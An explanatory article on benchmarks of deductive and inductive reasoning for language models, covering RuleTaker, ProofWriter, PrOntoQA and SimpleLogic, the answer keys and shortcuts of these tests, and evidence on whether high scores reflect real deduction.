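# Benchmarks of deductive and inductive reasoning for language models

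## What separates a deductive test from an inductive one?

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare language models. These models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and so to answer questions. Many reasoning benchmarks follow the old division in logic between deduction and induction. Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Induction is inferring a general rule from particular observations, which support the rule without guaranteeing it. Researchers want to measure both because mathematics rests on deduction and the empirical sciences rely heavily on induction.

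*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, an early set of twenty toy tasks for neural networks, including one for basic deduction and one for basic induction. Later tests are much harder, and some from 2025 and 2026 require a complete proof or a full statement of the hidden rule. On all of these tests, a high score may come from reasoning or from matching a problem's surface features to those of problems the model has seen before.

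### One small world, worked both ways

In practice, deductive and inductive tests differ in what the model receives and what it must produce. *Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both in terms of a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. In a deductive test, the model receives *f* and an *x*, and must work out *y*. In an inductive test, it receives a few pairs of *x* and *y* without *f*, and must find *f* or use it on a new input. For example, one of the paper's tasks is addition in an unfamiliar number base, where "Add 76 and 76 in base 8" is a deductive problem and "76 + 76 = 174; which base is this?" is an inductive one.

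Here is a smaller world, with names and adjectives borrowed from RuleTaker, the benchmark that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built out of simple English sentences. The model reads two of them:

- Bob is rough.
- All rough people are green.

Suppose Bob is rough and everything rough is green. Bob must then be green, because both statements can't be true if he is some other colour. It doesn't matter what "rough" and "green" mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) explains that a formal entailment holds because of the form of the sentences, so it still holds when the words are swapped consistently.

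Now take the rule away and supply cases instead. Alan is rough and green. So is Charlie, and so is Dave. The model must say what the rule is. "All rough people are green" is the natural proposal, but other rules fit the same three people equally well:

| Candidate rule | Alan, Charlie, Dave | Bob, who is rough | Eve, who is not rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rough people are green | fits | green | no prediction |
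| Everyone is green | fits | green | green |
| All rough people except Bob are green | fits | no prediction | no prediction |

This is underdetermination: several different rules fit all the observations given. The third rule looks perverse, but nothing in the observations counts against it.

Textbook accounts add two contrasts, which *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of reasoning in language models, lists in a table. Induction is defeasible, meaning that new information, such as one rough blue person, can overturn its conclusion, while a deductive conclusion holds as long as its premises do. Induction also goes beyond what its premises contain, while deduction only draws out what is already there. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept the second contrast in a narrow technical sense but think it is otherwise misleading. Nobody knew that Fermat's last theorem was true until Andrew Wiles proved it,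 even if the axioms already implied it.

### Who writes the answer key?

The difference matters most to whoever marks the answers. A program can mark a deductive test by deriving the answers from the rule base, which is the set of facts and if-then rules given for the questions. Suppose the rule base contains "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The program applies every rule to every known fact and gets "Bob is rough". It repeats this with the enlarged set of facts and gets "Bob is green". A third round produces nothing new, so it stops. This procedure is called forward chaining, and in a small finite world it finds every fact that follows from the rule base.

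Some statements, such as "Bob is kind", may be neither proved nor refuted by the rule base. In ordinary life the right answer would be "unknown", but many synthetic tests adopt the closed-world assumption, which counts anything that cannot be proved from the rule base as false. Every statement then has a definite truth value, so a program can generate thousands of questions with correct answers. If half the answers are "true" and half "false", the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing, is 50%. A score of 60% is then only 10 percentage points above chance. On a test with four options per question, where the chance level is 25%, the same score would be 35 points above chance.

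The program's certainty depends on sentences that translate cleanly into logic. Natural language inference, an older line of work on everyday language, relies on people to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer key records what typical annotators thought. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example "Some students managed to pass the exam". Most readers take it to mean that some students failed, and an annotator may well mark that as following. It doesn't follow logically, because every student may have passed. A model could do well on such a key by copying common human mistakes.

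An inductive test has no single correct answer until someone adds an assumption. *Instruction Induction* (2022) gives an example in which the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot". The rule could be "write the words that contain a T" or "write the three-letter words". More examples usually help, provided the possible rules give different outputs for them. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses sets of examples that fit both "add the same token twice" and "double the number of tokens" (a token is a unit of text, such as a word). Both rules turn two tokens into four, so no number of two-token inputs can distinguish them. A single three-token input is enough, because the first rule gives five tokens and the second gives six.

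One way to make inductive answers scorable is to restrict the class of possible rules. Suppose the test states in advance that exactly one of three attributes (rough, young or big) decides who is green. Alan is green, rough and young but not big, so being big can't be the deciding attribute. Charlie is green, rough and big but not young, which rules out being young and leaves only being rough. Similarly, if 76 + 76 = 174 is ordinary addition in some base, the final 4 is enough to show that the base is 8. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to rules for rewriting strings of letters. It uses only classes of rules narrow enough for a known algorithm to identify the right rule from a sufficient set of examples, called a characteristic sample.

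The other common assumption is a preference for short or simple rules, often called Occam's razor. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) score separately whether a hypothesis (a candidate rule proposed to explain the observations) accounts for everything observed and whether it exactly matches the simplest explanation. The test's designer has to check that no unintended rule is simpler. In the world of Alan, Charlie and Dave, the shortest rule is "Everyone is green", which is probably not the one the designer intended. The designer has to rule it out by adding someone like Eve, who is neither rough nor green. "All rough people are green" is then preferred over the version with an exception for Bob because it is shorter.

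Once the model is told that one of three attributes decides who is green, the answer "rough" follows with certainty from that statement and the observations, which makes the inference deductive. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use this point to challenge the whole distinction between deduction and induction, though they stop short of claiming that all reasoning is deductive. Their example is fitting a straight line to data. Once the family of lines and the measure of error are fixed, the best line follows mathematically, and the only uncertainty is whether those assumptions suit the problem. The objection is less serious for benchmarks than it looks, because a designer can still choose whether to give the model the rule or make the model search for it, and these are different tasks even if both can be written as proofs.

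A test can also ask the model to predict held-out cases instead of stating the rule. These cases are kept from the model and used to check whether its rule or skill generalises. The choice of cases matters a good deal. If Bob is rough, he is green under both "All rough people are green" and "Everyone is green", so a correct prediction about him cannot show which rule the model is using.

Both kinds of test can be contaminated, meaning that a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies, so the model can reproduce the answers from memory. Hua and colleagues generate their data at random so that they can replace it with a fresh set. Sun and Saparov use made-up categories such as "wumpus", about which a model should have learned little in training.

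### Labels that point the wrong way

Papers disagree about which benchmarks test deduction and which test induction, even though the definitions are simple. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists bAbI task 15 as a test of induction, along with EntailmentBank, a collection of science questions whose answers come with step-by-step proofs. It lists bAbI task 16 as a test of deduction. In its example of induction, sheep are afraid of wolves, cats of dogs and mice of cats, and Gertrude is a sheep. The solver has to name what Gertrude is afraid of, and the answer, wolves, follows from the problem's general statement about sheep. In its example of deduction, Lily is a swan and is white, Bernhard is green, and Greg is a swan. The solver has to give Greg's colour. The expected answer is white, but the problem contains no general statement about swans, so the solver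 has to infer one from a single bird.

In the original paper, Weston and colleagues named task 15 "Basic Deduction" and task 16 "Basic Induction", so the survey has the two backwards. Clark and colleagues also describe task 15 as applying a stated rule to an instance. The survey reports results from *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023), a comparison of models that labels both tasks correctly and classifies EntailmentBank as deductive. *Quantifying the Capabilities of LLMs across Scale and Precision* (2024) also treats task 16 as inductive. The table of datasets in *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023) lists "bAbI" twice, once as deductive and once as inductive, without task numbers.

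Even when it is correctly labelled as induction, task 16 is not purely inductive. *Selection-Inference* (2022) points out that a solver can first infer a rule about swans and then apply it to Greg, and the second step is deduction. Jahrens and Martinetz (2018), in *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, also found that about 6% of the samples in task 16 allow more than one answer, although Weston and colleagues describe all their tasks as noiseless and say a human reader can potentially score 100%. In one of these samples, Julius is a green frog, Lily and Brian are gray frogs, and the question is the colour of Greg, a fourth frog. The answer key gives gray, which follows the majority. In other samples the key goes against the better-supported answer, so a solver who weighed the evidence perfectly would lose marks.

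Whether a benchmark tests deduction or induction can also depend on the model being tested. Clark and colleagues note that most bAbI tasks leave their rules unstated. In one, the model is given the fact that Mary went to the hallway and must answer where she is. An untrained network must learn from the training examples that going to a place puts a person there, but a present-day language model has already learned this. Something similar probably holds for CLUTRR, a set of short family stories that several of these papers class as inductive. A model that has already learned that a parent's parent is a grandparent has no rule left to find. It is safer to ignore the label and check whether the model already has the general rule, from the problem or from earlier training, or must come up with it.

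### What would count as a sign of reasoning?

Correctly labelling a test as deductive or inductive does not show how a model got its score. Researchers do not agree on what "reasoning" means. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews definitions from the field and concludes that the meaning is not clear at all, and Clark and colleagues expressly leave open whether their model is "reasoning". Behaviour is easier to agree on. A shortcut is a feature or strategy that yields right answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. On familiar problems, a model that relies on shortcuts can do as well as one that applies rules. Their results should differ under the following conditions, though none is decisive alone, since a model with enough memorised patterns could perform like one that applies rules under any of them for a while.

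- Success on new distributions of problems. A program that generates problems leaves statistical habits in them, for instance a tendency for longer rule bases to go with "true". If the designer changes how the program picks its facts and rules, those habits change while the logic stays the same. Someone who applies the rules loses nothing.
- Indifference to irrelevant changes. Put "kind" for "rough" throughout, shuffle the sentences, add a remark about a cat. Bob's colour still follows exactly as before, and a model whose answer flips was relying on something other than the logic.
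- Success at greater depth. Proof depth is the number of rule applications on the longest branch of the shallowest proof of a conclusion; going from "Bob is big" to "Bob is green" has depth two. Whoever can apply a rule should be able to apply another to the result, so a designer can train a model on shallow proofs and test it on deeper ones. Very long problems are poor evidence, though. Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn that a failure there may only reflect a limit on how much text the model can handle.
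- A correct derivation. A coin gets half of all balanced true-or-false questions right, and a model can reach a true conclusion through a bad inference. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore have models write proofs that a program checks. Nobody is likely to guess a valid ten-line proof.
- A rule that holds on new cases. For induction this is the nearest thing to a checked proof: take the rule the model proposed and try it on people it has not seen, above all on people like Eve, about whom the rival rules disagree.

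## How does a synthetic rule base test deduction?

Clark and colleagues built RuleTaker in 2020 to test whether a neural network could learn to apply rules written in English without first translating them into formal logic. Training a network takes many questions, so they wrote a program that generates 100,000 for each of five datasets and works out the answers.

### From a random theory to a question

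The program works in logic until the last step. It first generates a theory, a small rule base of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Each rule has one or two conditions and one conclusion. Half the questions come from theories about people with attributes such as "big" or "young", and half from theories about animals that also do things to one another, as in "the cat chases the dog". Half the questions of each kind come from theories that allow "not".

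One of the paper's examples concerns four people and has four rules. Big people are rough, rough people are green, anyone both round and big is blue, and anyone both young and round is kind. Forward chaining on this theory adds these conclusions:

| Person | Stated facts | First round adds | Second round adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | blue, rough, young | green | nothing |
| Bob | big, round | rough, blue | green |
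| Charlie | big, blue, green | rough | nothing |
| Dave | green, rough | nothing | nothing |

"Bob is green" is therefore true, with a proof depth of two. The program discards any theory that contradicts itself or has no conclusions deep enough for the dataset. The five datasets contain questions up to depth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, respectively. At depth 0, the answer appears directly in the text.

The program then picks its questions. For a theory of depth two, it takes one provable fact at each depth from zero to two, say "Bob is big", "Bob is rough" and "Bob is green", as three true statements. It adds three false ones by negating provable facts of the same depths ("Bob is not green"). It also takes six facts that it could not prove, which count as false, and negates three of them to make true statements. That gives twelve questions, six true and six false. A theory of depth *d* yields up to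 4(*d* + 1) questions. Without this balance, a network could score well by always giving the more common answer.

The program cannot prove "Bob is kind". The only rule about kindness is that someone who is young and round is kind. Bob is round, but no fact or rule establishes that he is young. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that cannot be proved is false, so "Bob is kind" is false and "Bob is not kind" is true. In an odder example from Clark and colleagues, the only rule is that a car without gas does not work. Their model will conclude that the car isn't working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

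The program then turns the theory and the questions into English, using a few fixed templates such as "All rough people are green" and "If someone is rough then they are green". The network reads the whole theory followed by one statement, and outputs true or false. No theory appears in both the training and the test questions.

### What the first models scored

The main model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which Clark and colleagues fine-tuned, meaning that they trained it further on RuleTaker questions. On new questions from the dataset it had trained on, it scored 99% or better. They also tested each version on questions deeper than any in its training. The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

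| Deepest questions in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

A model trained on questions up to depth 3 still scored 97.6% at depth 5 (fourth row), which is the result people remember. A model trained up to depth 2 scored 37.2% on the same questions (third row), which is just as informative. It isn't obvious why one more level of training should make such a difference for a model that had learned to chain rules.

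A score of 37.2% is also worse than guessing. Clark and colleagues explain the depth-0 model's low scores by saying that it learned in training to label every fact false unless the text stated it. Most of the deeper questions are about provable facts, so this approach often gives the wrong answer. The depth-2 model probably does something similar when a proof is too long for it.

RoBERTa had to answer without writing down any intermediate steps. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) studied newer models under the same constraint in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. They found that training on gradually harder problems extends the depth of reasoning a model can reach, up to a limit.

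### The less quoted results

Besides varying depth, Clark and colleagues took questions whose answer was "true" and deleted one sentence of the theory at a time. Without "Big people are rough", nothing makes Bob green, so the answer should change to "false". Deleting a remark about Charlie should leave the answer unchanged. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. When the proof needed the sentence, the model changed its answer only 81% of the time and otherwise still answered "true", which a theorem prover would never do.

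The model's overall accuracy on these altered theories was 96.3%, but this average greatly overstates its robustness. A theory has about 19 sentences and a proof uses only a few of them, so 93,232 of the 113,978 deletions removed a sentence the proof didn't need.

A second check used rule bases that people had written by hand. The model did very well on a classic logic puzzle about which birds can fly, but had more trouble with electrical circuits. On the hardest of four circuit rule bases, which has twelve rules, the version with the deepest training scored 76.7%. The version trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5%, and even the depth-0 model, which can only look up facts, scored 91.9%. Most of these questions must therefore be answerable by calling everything false unless the text states it, so high scores here are weak evidence of deduction.

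Nearly all the errors of the deeper-trained models were on conclusions of rules whose conditions had not been met, roughly like saying that a bulb glows in a circuit with no current. These errors were most common where a rule's conclusion was about one thing (the bulb) and its conditions were about others (the circuit, the current). RuleTaker's generator hardly ever produces such rules, but a person who understood what "if" means would not need to have seen one before. Clark and colleagues call such gaps blind spots and suggest designing the training data to cover the different types of inference more systematically.

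The third check was ParaRules, 40,000 questions on theories that crowdworkers had put into their own words. One crowdworker turned three facts about Alan into "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." The best model without training on such paraphrases scored 66.6% overall, with 85.8% on questions that only required finding a stated fact and 25.4% at depth 4. Small misreadings probably add up along a chain of deductions, and the model's tendency to answer "false" would explain why the score falls so far below 50%. A model also trained on paraphrases scored 98.8% on test wordings it had not seen.

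ParaRules also includes some inferences that are not strictly deductive. In one theory, Charlie has green teeth, and the correct answer depends on treating him as green. Clark and colleagues admit that this step has no strict justification. They want a model that tolerates loose phrasing but draws only rigorous conclusions, and they accept that these aims conflict.

In RoBERTa's favour, crude word matching does not solve the datasets that require deduction, since a much simpler network scored between 58% and 68% on them. But when Clark and colleagues consistently replaced every word with a random one and trained RoBERTa on the result, it scored 83.3% instead of 99.3%. The logic was the same in both versions, so part of the original score depended on RoBERTa's earlier training on English. These results fit Clark and colleagues' cautious description of the model as emulating the output of a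 formal reasoner.

### Asking for the proof

Tafjord and Clark, two of RuleTaker's three creators, later worked with Dalvi Mishra to train a model that gives a proof along with its answer (*ProofWriter*, 2020). The proof names each fact and rule it uses and each intermediate conclusion. For Bob, it would cite "Bob is big" and the rule about big people, conclude that he is rough, and then cite the rule about rough people. A proof scores only if it exactly matches one of the valid proofs, and some questions have more than 3,000 of them.

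A second version of the data drops the closed-world assumption. Its theories can include explicit negative statements, and a third answer, "unknown", applies to anything that can be neither proved nor disproved from the theory. "Bob is kind" would now be unknown. Another task is to find a single missing fact that would make an unknown statement provable, such as "Bob is young" for "Bob is kind".

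Tafjord and colleagues also repaired some faults in RuleTaker, where a program writes the answer key and its errors can make the key unreliable. A bug in the original generator had let through a few theories in which the same fact could be true or false, depending on how one resolved circular negations.

ProofWriter compares two ways of getting a proof. The all-at-once model writes the answer and the entire proof in one go. The iterative model writes a single one-step conclusion, a program adds it to the theory, and the model reads the enlarged theory and writes another, until it finds nothing new. Both are versions of T5, a language model that produces text, and neither saw questions or proofs deeper than 3 in training. Under the closed-world assumption they scored as follows, in per cent:

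| Proof depth | All-at-once: answers | All-at-once: proofs | Iterative: answers | Iterative: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

At depth 5, the all-at-once model answered 72.9% of the questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 27.4%. It therefore answered at least 45% of the questions correctly without a correct proof, which a benchmark that marked only answers would have missed. The gap is mostly due to the model's lack of training on proofs that deep, since a model that had also trained on depth-5 proofs got 89.3% of them right.

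The answer scores also cast some doubt on how general RuleTaker's best-known result is. RoBERTa, trained up to depth 3, reached 97.6% at depth 5. On nearly the same data, the all-at-once T5 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) reached 72.9%, while a T5 with 770 million reached 92.3%. How well a skill carries over to greater depth evidently depends on the model and what it has to write, and larger models don't always do better.

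For practical purposes, the iterative model is clearly better. Each step in its proofs is one it actually took, whereas an all-at-once proof may be a justification generated after the model has reached its answer. But an ordinary program runs the loop, which is forward chaining, and the network only has to find one valid step at a time. Its steady scores at depth 5 are therefore good evidence that it can apply a single rule, but weak evidence that it can plan a chain of them. The method is also inefficient, because it derives everything derivable before using the question.

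Other successors changed the rules. *RuleBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) attached probabilities to them, such as a 0.7 probability that two people are married if they have a child together.

### Random theories are mostly easy

RuleTaker and ProofWriter generate their theories at random, which rarely produces hard problems, even though RuleTaker's language can express very hard ones. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, measured this by giving RuleTaker's theories to Z3, a standard automatic solver. They counted how often Z3 had to try out a value for a statement and how often it had to backtrack from a dead end. Both counts were zero for the median RuleTaker problem.

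To make harder test problems, researchers borrowed from work on satisfiability. A set of statements is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its basic claims makes every statement true. Deduction is closely related, because "Bob is green" follows from a theory exactly when adding "Bob is not green" makes the theory unsatisfiable.

Researchers in that field had long known where random problems become difficult. Such a problem can consist of *n* basic claims and *m* random rules that each connect three of them, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". Nearly every set of rules is satisfiable when *m*/*n* is low, because there are few constraints, and almost none is when it is high. In a narrow band in between, about half the sets are satisfiable, and superficial features such as the number of rules no longer predict the answer. Richardson and Sabharwal drew most of their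 problems from this band and translated them into English.

They then tested models trained on ordinary RuleTaker questions on hard theories in the same style. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.6%, and T5's from 97.5% to 57.7%. Always giving the more common answer would score 50%. Each new problem had only five to seven basic claims.

This striking drop shows that a 98% score on RuleTaker doesn't establish a general ability to deduce, though the models may still have learned forward chaining. Suppose a theory contains the rules that Bob is rough if he is big and that he is rough if he is not big, but no fact about his size. He is rough either way, but without the closed-world assumption, forward chaining can't derive this because it has no fact to start from. Hard satisfiability problems require this kind of reasoning by cases, so even a model that did forward chaining perfectly would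 get some of them wrong.

Training on hard problems helped a good deal, and T5 then averaged 93.4% on new problems with 5 to 12 basic claims. Its accuracy fell to 80.7% on hard problems with 20 claims and to 51.8%, which is close to guessing, on those with 50. Some of the larger problems were longer than any text in T5's original training, so length may explain part of the fall. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that such models are still far from learning the algorithms behind deduction.

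### Checking each step

By 2022, large language models could write out their reasoning before answering if they were shown a few worked examples, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA to check that written reasoning line by line. Each problem describes a small hierarchy of categories, such as one in which every cat is a carnivore and every carnivore is a mammal. Categories also have properties, such as not being herbivorous. The only kind of inference needed is applying a rule to a known fact, as in the earlier step from "Bob is rough" to "Bob is green."

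Designers keep these rule bases simple so that they can vary one thing at a time. Saparov and He set the number of proof steps at one, three or five and put the sentences either in the order of the proof or in reverse. They also chose whether the categories were real and truly described, real but falsely described ("All mammals are cats"), or invented, like the wumpus.

Their first problems contained a shortcut. If the question was whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, the text held exactly one sentence of the form "Every … is a vertebrate" or "Every … is not a vertebrate". A model could find that sentence and answer according to whether it contained "not", ignoring what it was about. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they tested, answered these problems almost perfectly. They removed the shortcut by adding a distractor, an extra sentence such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", so that this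 strategy no longer worked. RuleTaker's theories are much messier and may well contain shortcuts that are harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues studied this question in 2022 with a benchmark called SimpleLogic.

A program marks the model's answer by translating each sentence back into logic and checking whether it follows from what came before, whether it skips a step, and whether it helps reach the conclusion. The last check matters most. Suppose the model has to show that Fae the cat is not herbivorous and has already established that Fae is a carnivore. If it then writes that Fae is a mammal, the step is valid but leads away from the goal.

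In the five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of InstructGPT's individual steps were strictly valid, but it completed only about 55% of the proofs when the sentences came in reverse order. Its first error was usually a valid but useless step, after which it often failed to return to the correct proof. Sampling 40 answers and choosing the most favoured one made no real difference, and neither did examples that showed how to recover from a wrong turn. It did much better with real categories that were described accurately, partly because it could use prior knowledge about animals to skip steps.

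Saparov and He also found that right answers and acceptable proofs mostly went together, and they concluded that answer accuracy is a fair measure of reasoning. This seems to contradict ProofWriter, where answer accuracy and proof accuracy differed widely at depth 5. The order of writing may explain the difference. ProofWriter's all-at-once model gives its answer before its proof, while InstructGPT wrote the steps first and could use them to reach the answer. Saparov and He also counted a proof as correct if it skipped steps or strayed from the proof and later returned to it. They had removed the obvious shortcut, so their conclusion may not hold for benchmarks that nobody has checked for shortcuts.

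The shorter PrOntoQA problems no longer separate the best models. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) tested leading models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 on problems of one to three steps, with false descriptions and distractors. GPT-3 scored 47% when asked directly and at most 69% with help from the prompt. The 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 100% when prompted to reason forward from the facts, and their correct answers contained every step the proof needed. But InstructGPT had already handled three steps fairly well in 2022, so these scores don't show how the newer models would do on long proofs.

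McGinness and Baumgartner also got 100% from Phi-4, a much smaller model, by having it translate each problem into a standard format and passing the result to Z3. Z3 does all the deduction, taking 1 to 10 milliseconds per problem.

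## Can a model score well on a rule base without learning to deduce?

A model can score well on a rule base without learning to deduce. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration with SimpleLogic, a benchmark so simple that a failure would be hard to excuse. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and some adjectives that may apply to her. The text gives facts ("Alice is big"), rules ("If big and round, then blue") and a query ("Alice is blue?"), and the model answers true or false. The sentences aren't paraphrased, the word "not" never appears, and a query that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

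Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It has at least one fact and up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. Proof depth ranges from 0 to 6. A false query has no proof, so its depth is how far back a search from the query must go before every route fails.

### Weights that solve every problem

Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018 that processes a text in 12 successive layers. Each layer updates the model's internal representation of every word at the same time. The model answers after the last layer without writing out intermediate steps, so it might have too few layers for the task.

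They ruled this out by proving that, for a BERT with *n* layers, some setting of the weights solves every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most *n* − 2 steps. The proof constructs a setting in which the first layer sorts the text into facts, conditions and conclusions, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining.

In each round, the layer first matches each condition of each rule to a fact or conclusion in the text with the same adjective and copies its truth value. The copied value is approximate, between 0.8 and 1 for something already proved and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. The layer then adds up the values of each rule's three conditions, after padding shorter rules with conditions that are always true, and marks the conclusion as proved if the total reaches 2.4. Three proved conditions give at least 2.4, while two proved and one unproved give at most 2.2, so the approximation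 doesn't affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues put these weights into an ordinary 12-layer BERT, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. SimpleLogic problems only go up to depth 6, so BERT has enough capacity to solve them. The theorem does not show whether training would find such weights.

### Two ways of drawing the same problems

To train BERT, a program has to draw problems from this space. Drawing each problem with equal probability would be useless, because over 99.99% of those drawn would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods.

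The first draws the rules first. Suppose the program picks the facts that Alice is big and round, and these rules:

- If young and big, then kind.
- If big, then rough.
- If big and round, then blue.

The program then runs forward chaining, which proves that Alice is rough and blue. "Young" and "kind" remain unproved, so they count as false. The program picks one adjective at random as the query and records the correct answer as its label.

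The second method draws the labels first. The program labels it true that Alice is big, round, rough and blue, and false that she is young or kind. It then takes "big" and "round" as the facts and draws rules that agree with the labels. It can include "If big, then rough" but not "If big, then kind", which would prove something labeled false. This method can produce exactly the same problem as the first.

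Both methods can produce any problem in the space, but they produce some kinds more often than others. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems by each method, trained one BERT on each set, and tested both models on both kinds. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the chance level is 50:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
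|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Anyone who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that BERT had learned to deduce, as readers of RuleTaker's scores did. In the third row, however, accuracy is low and rises from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6. A model that chained rules but failed on long proofs should get worse with depth, so that can't explain these scores.

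BERT scored 95.6% at depth 6 after training on a mixture of both kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues then altered the labels-first method slightly, so that a conclusion tended to have more alternative proofs. On these new problems, the same model's accuracy fell to 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6.

### Shortcuts that come from the logic

SimpleLogic contains shortcuts that come from deduction itself, rather than from the habits of human writers, as in many other datasets. Adding a rule to a SimpleLogic problem can create new conclusions but never removes one. Problems with more rules therefore tend to have more true statements, so a randomly chosen query is more likely to be true. Among the rules-first problems, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model could do well on the longer problems by answering "true" whenever a problem has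 many rules.

This depends on the absence of "not". In one RuleTaker example, a car without gas isn't working, and adding the fact that the car has gas removes that conclusion. The tendency is probably weaker in theories that contain "not", but it should appear fully in RuleTaker's theories without it.

The number of facts works in the same way as the number of rules. Zhang and colleagues also define a less obvious feature, the branching factor, which is the average number of adjectives per statement:

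branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length includes its conclusion. The small problem above has two facts and rules of length 3, 2 and 3, so its branching factor is (2 + 8) / 5 = 2. A rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one, so a higher branching factor makes "true" less likely. Features can also combine, and some useful combinations may be too complicated for a person to think of.

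These correlations differ between the two kinds of problem, which would explain why a model that relies on them fails when it moves from one to the other. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured them on their own versions of the datasets. The best single clue in the rules-first problems was the number of rules that conclude the query, which had a correlation of 0.49 with the answer "true", compared with only 0.09 in the labels-first problems. The correlation for the number of facts changed sign, from 0.12 in the rules-first problems to −0.17 in the labels-first ones, so a model that had learned from the former to favour "true" when there are many facts would be biased in the wrong direction on the latter.

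To test whether BERT used the correlations in the data, Zhang and colleagues removed the one between the number of rules and the label. They discarded surplus problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80, which covers about 90% of the data. At depth 6, the original rules-first model scored 88.3% on the balanced problems, down from 95.5%. Since these problems were selected from the kind it had trained on, it must have been using the number of rules. A new model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% on labels-first problems at depth 6, up from 57.3%, but most of the errors remained.

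Removing the other features too would mean throwing away a lot of data. Among rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". A balanced set can keep only as many true problems as there are false ones, so the program must generate about 5.5 times as many problems as it keeps. If the branching factor is also between 2.65 and 2.75, the share of "true" rises to 97.5% and the multiple to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the figures are 99.1% and 55.6. These figures are for a single combination of values of just three features, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the features jointly is infeasible. The arithmetic is convincing if problems are drawn at random and then filtered, but it doesn't rule out constructing balanced problems directly.

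### What a failed transfer proves

Zhang and colleagues infer that BERT has not learned to reason. The correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on which program generated it, so a model that had learned the correct procedure would succeed on problems from either program. BERT doesn't, so it learned some other procedure. This part of the argument is sound, and other groups have found similar failures. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers*, and their rules-first BERT scored 50.0% on labels-first problems at depth 6. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) tested models on a different set of logic problems. Models trained on hard random examples did best on chains of five statements and worse on both longer and shorter ones. A model that had learned to link statements would presumably do at least as well on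 shorter chains as on chains of five.

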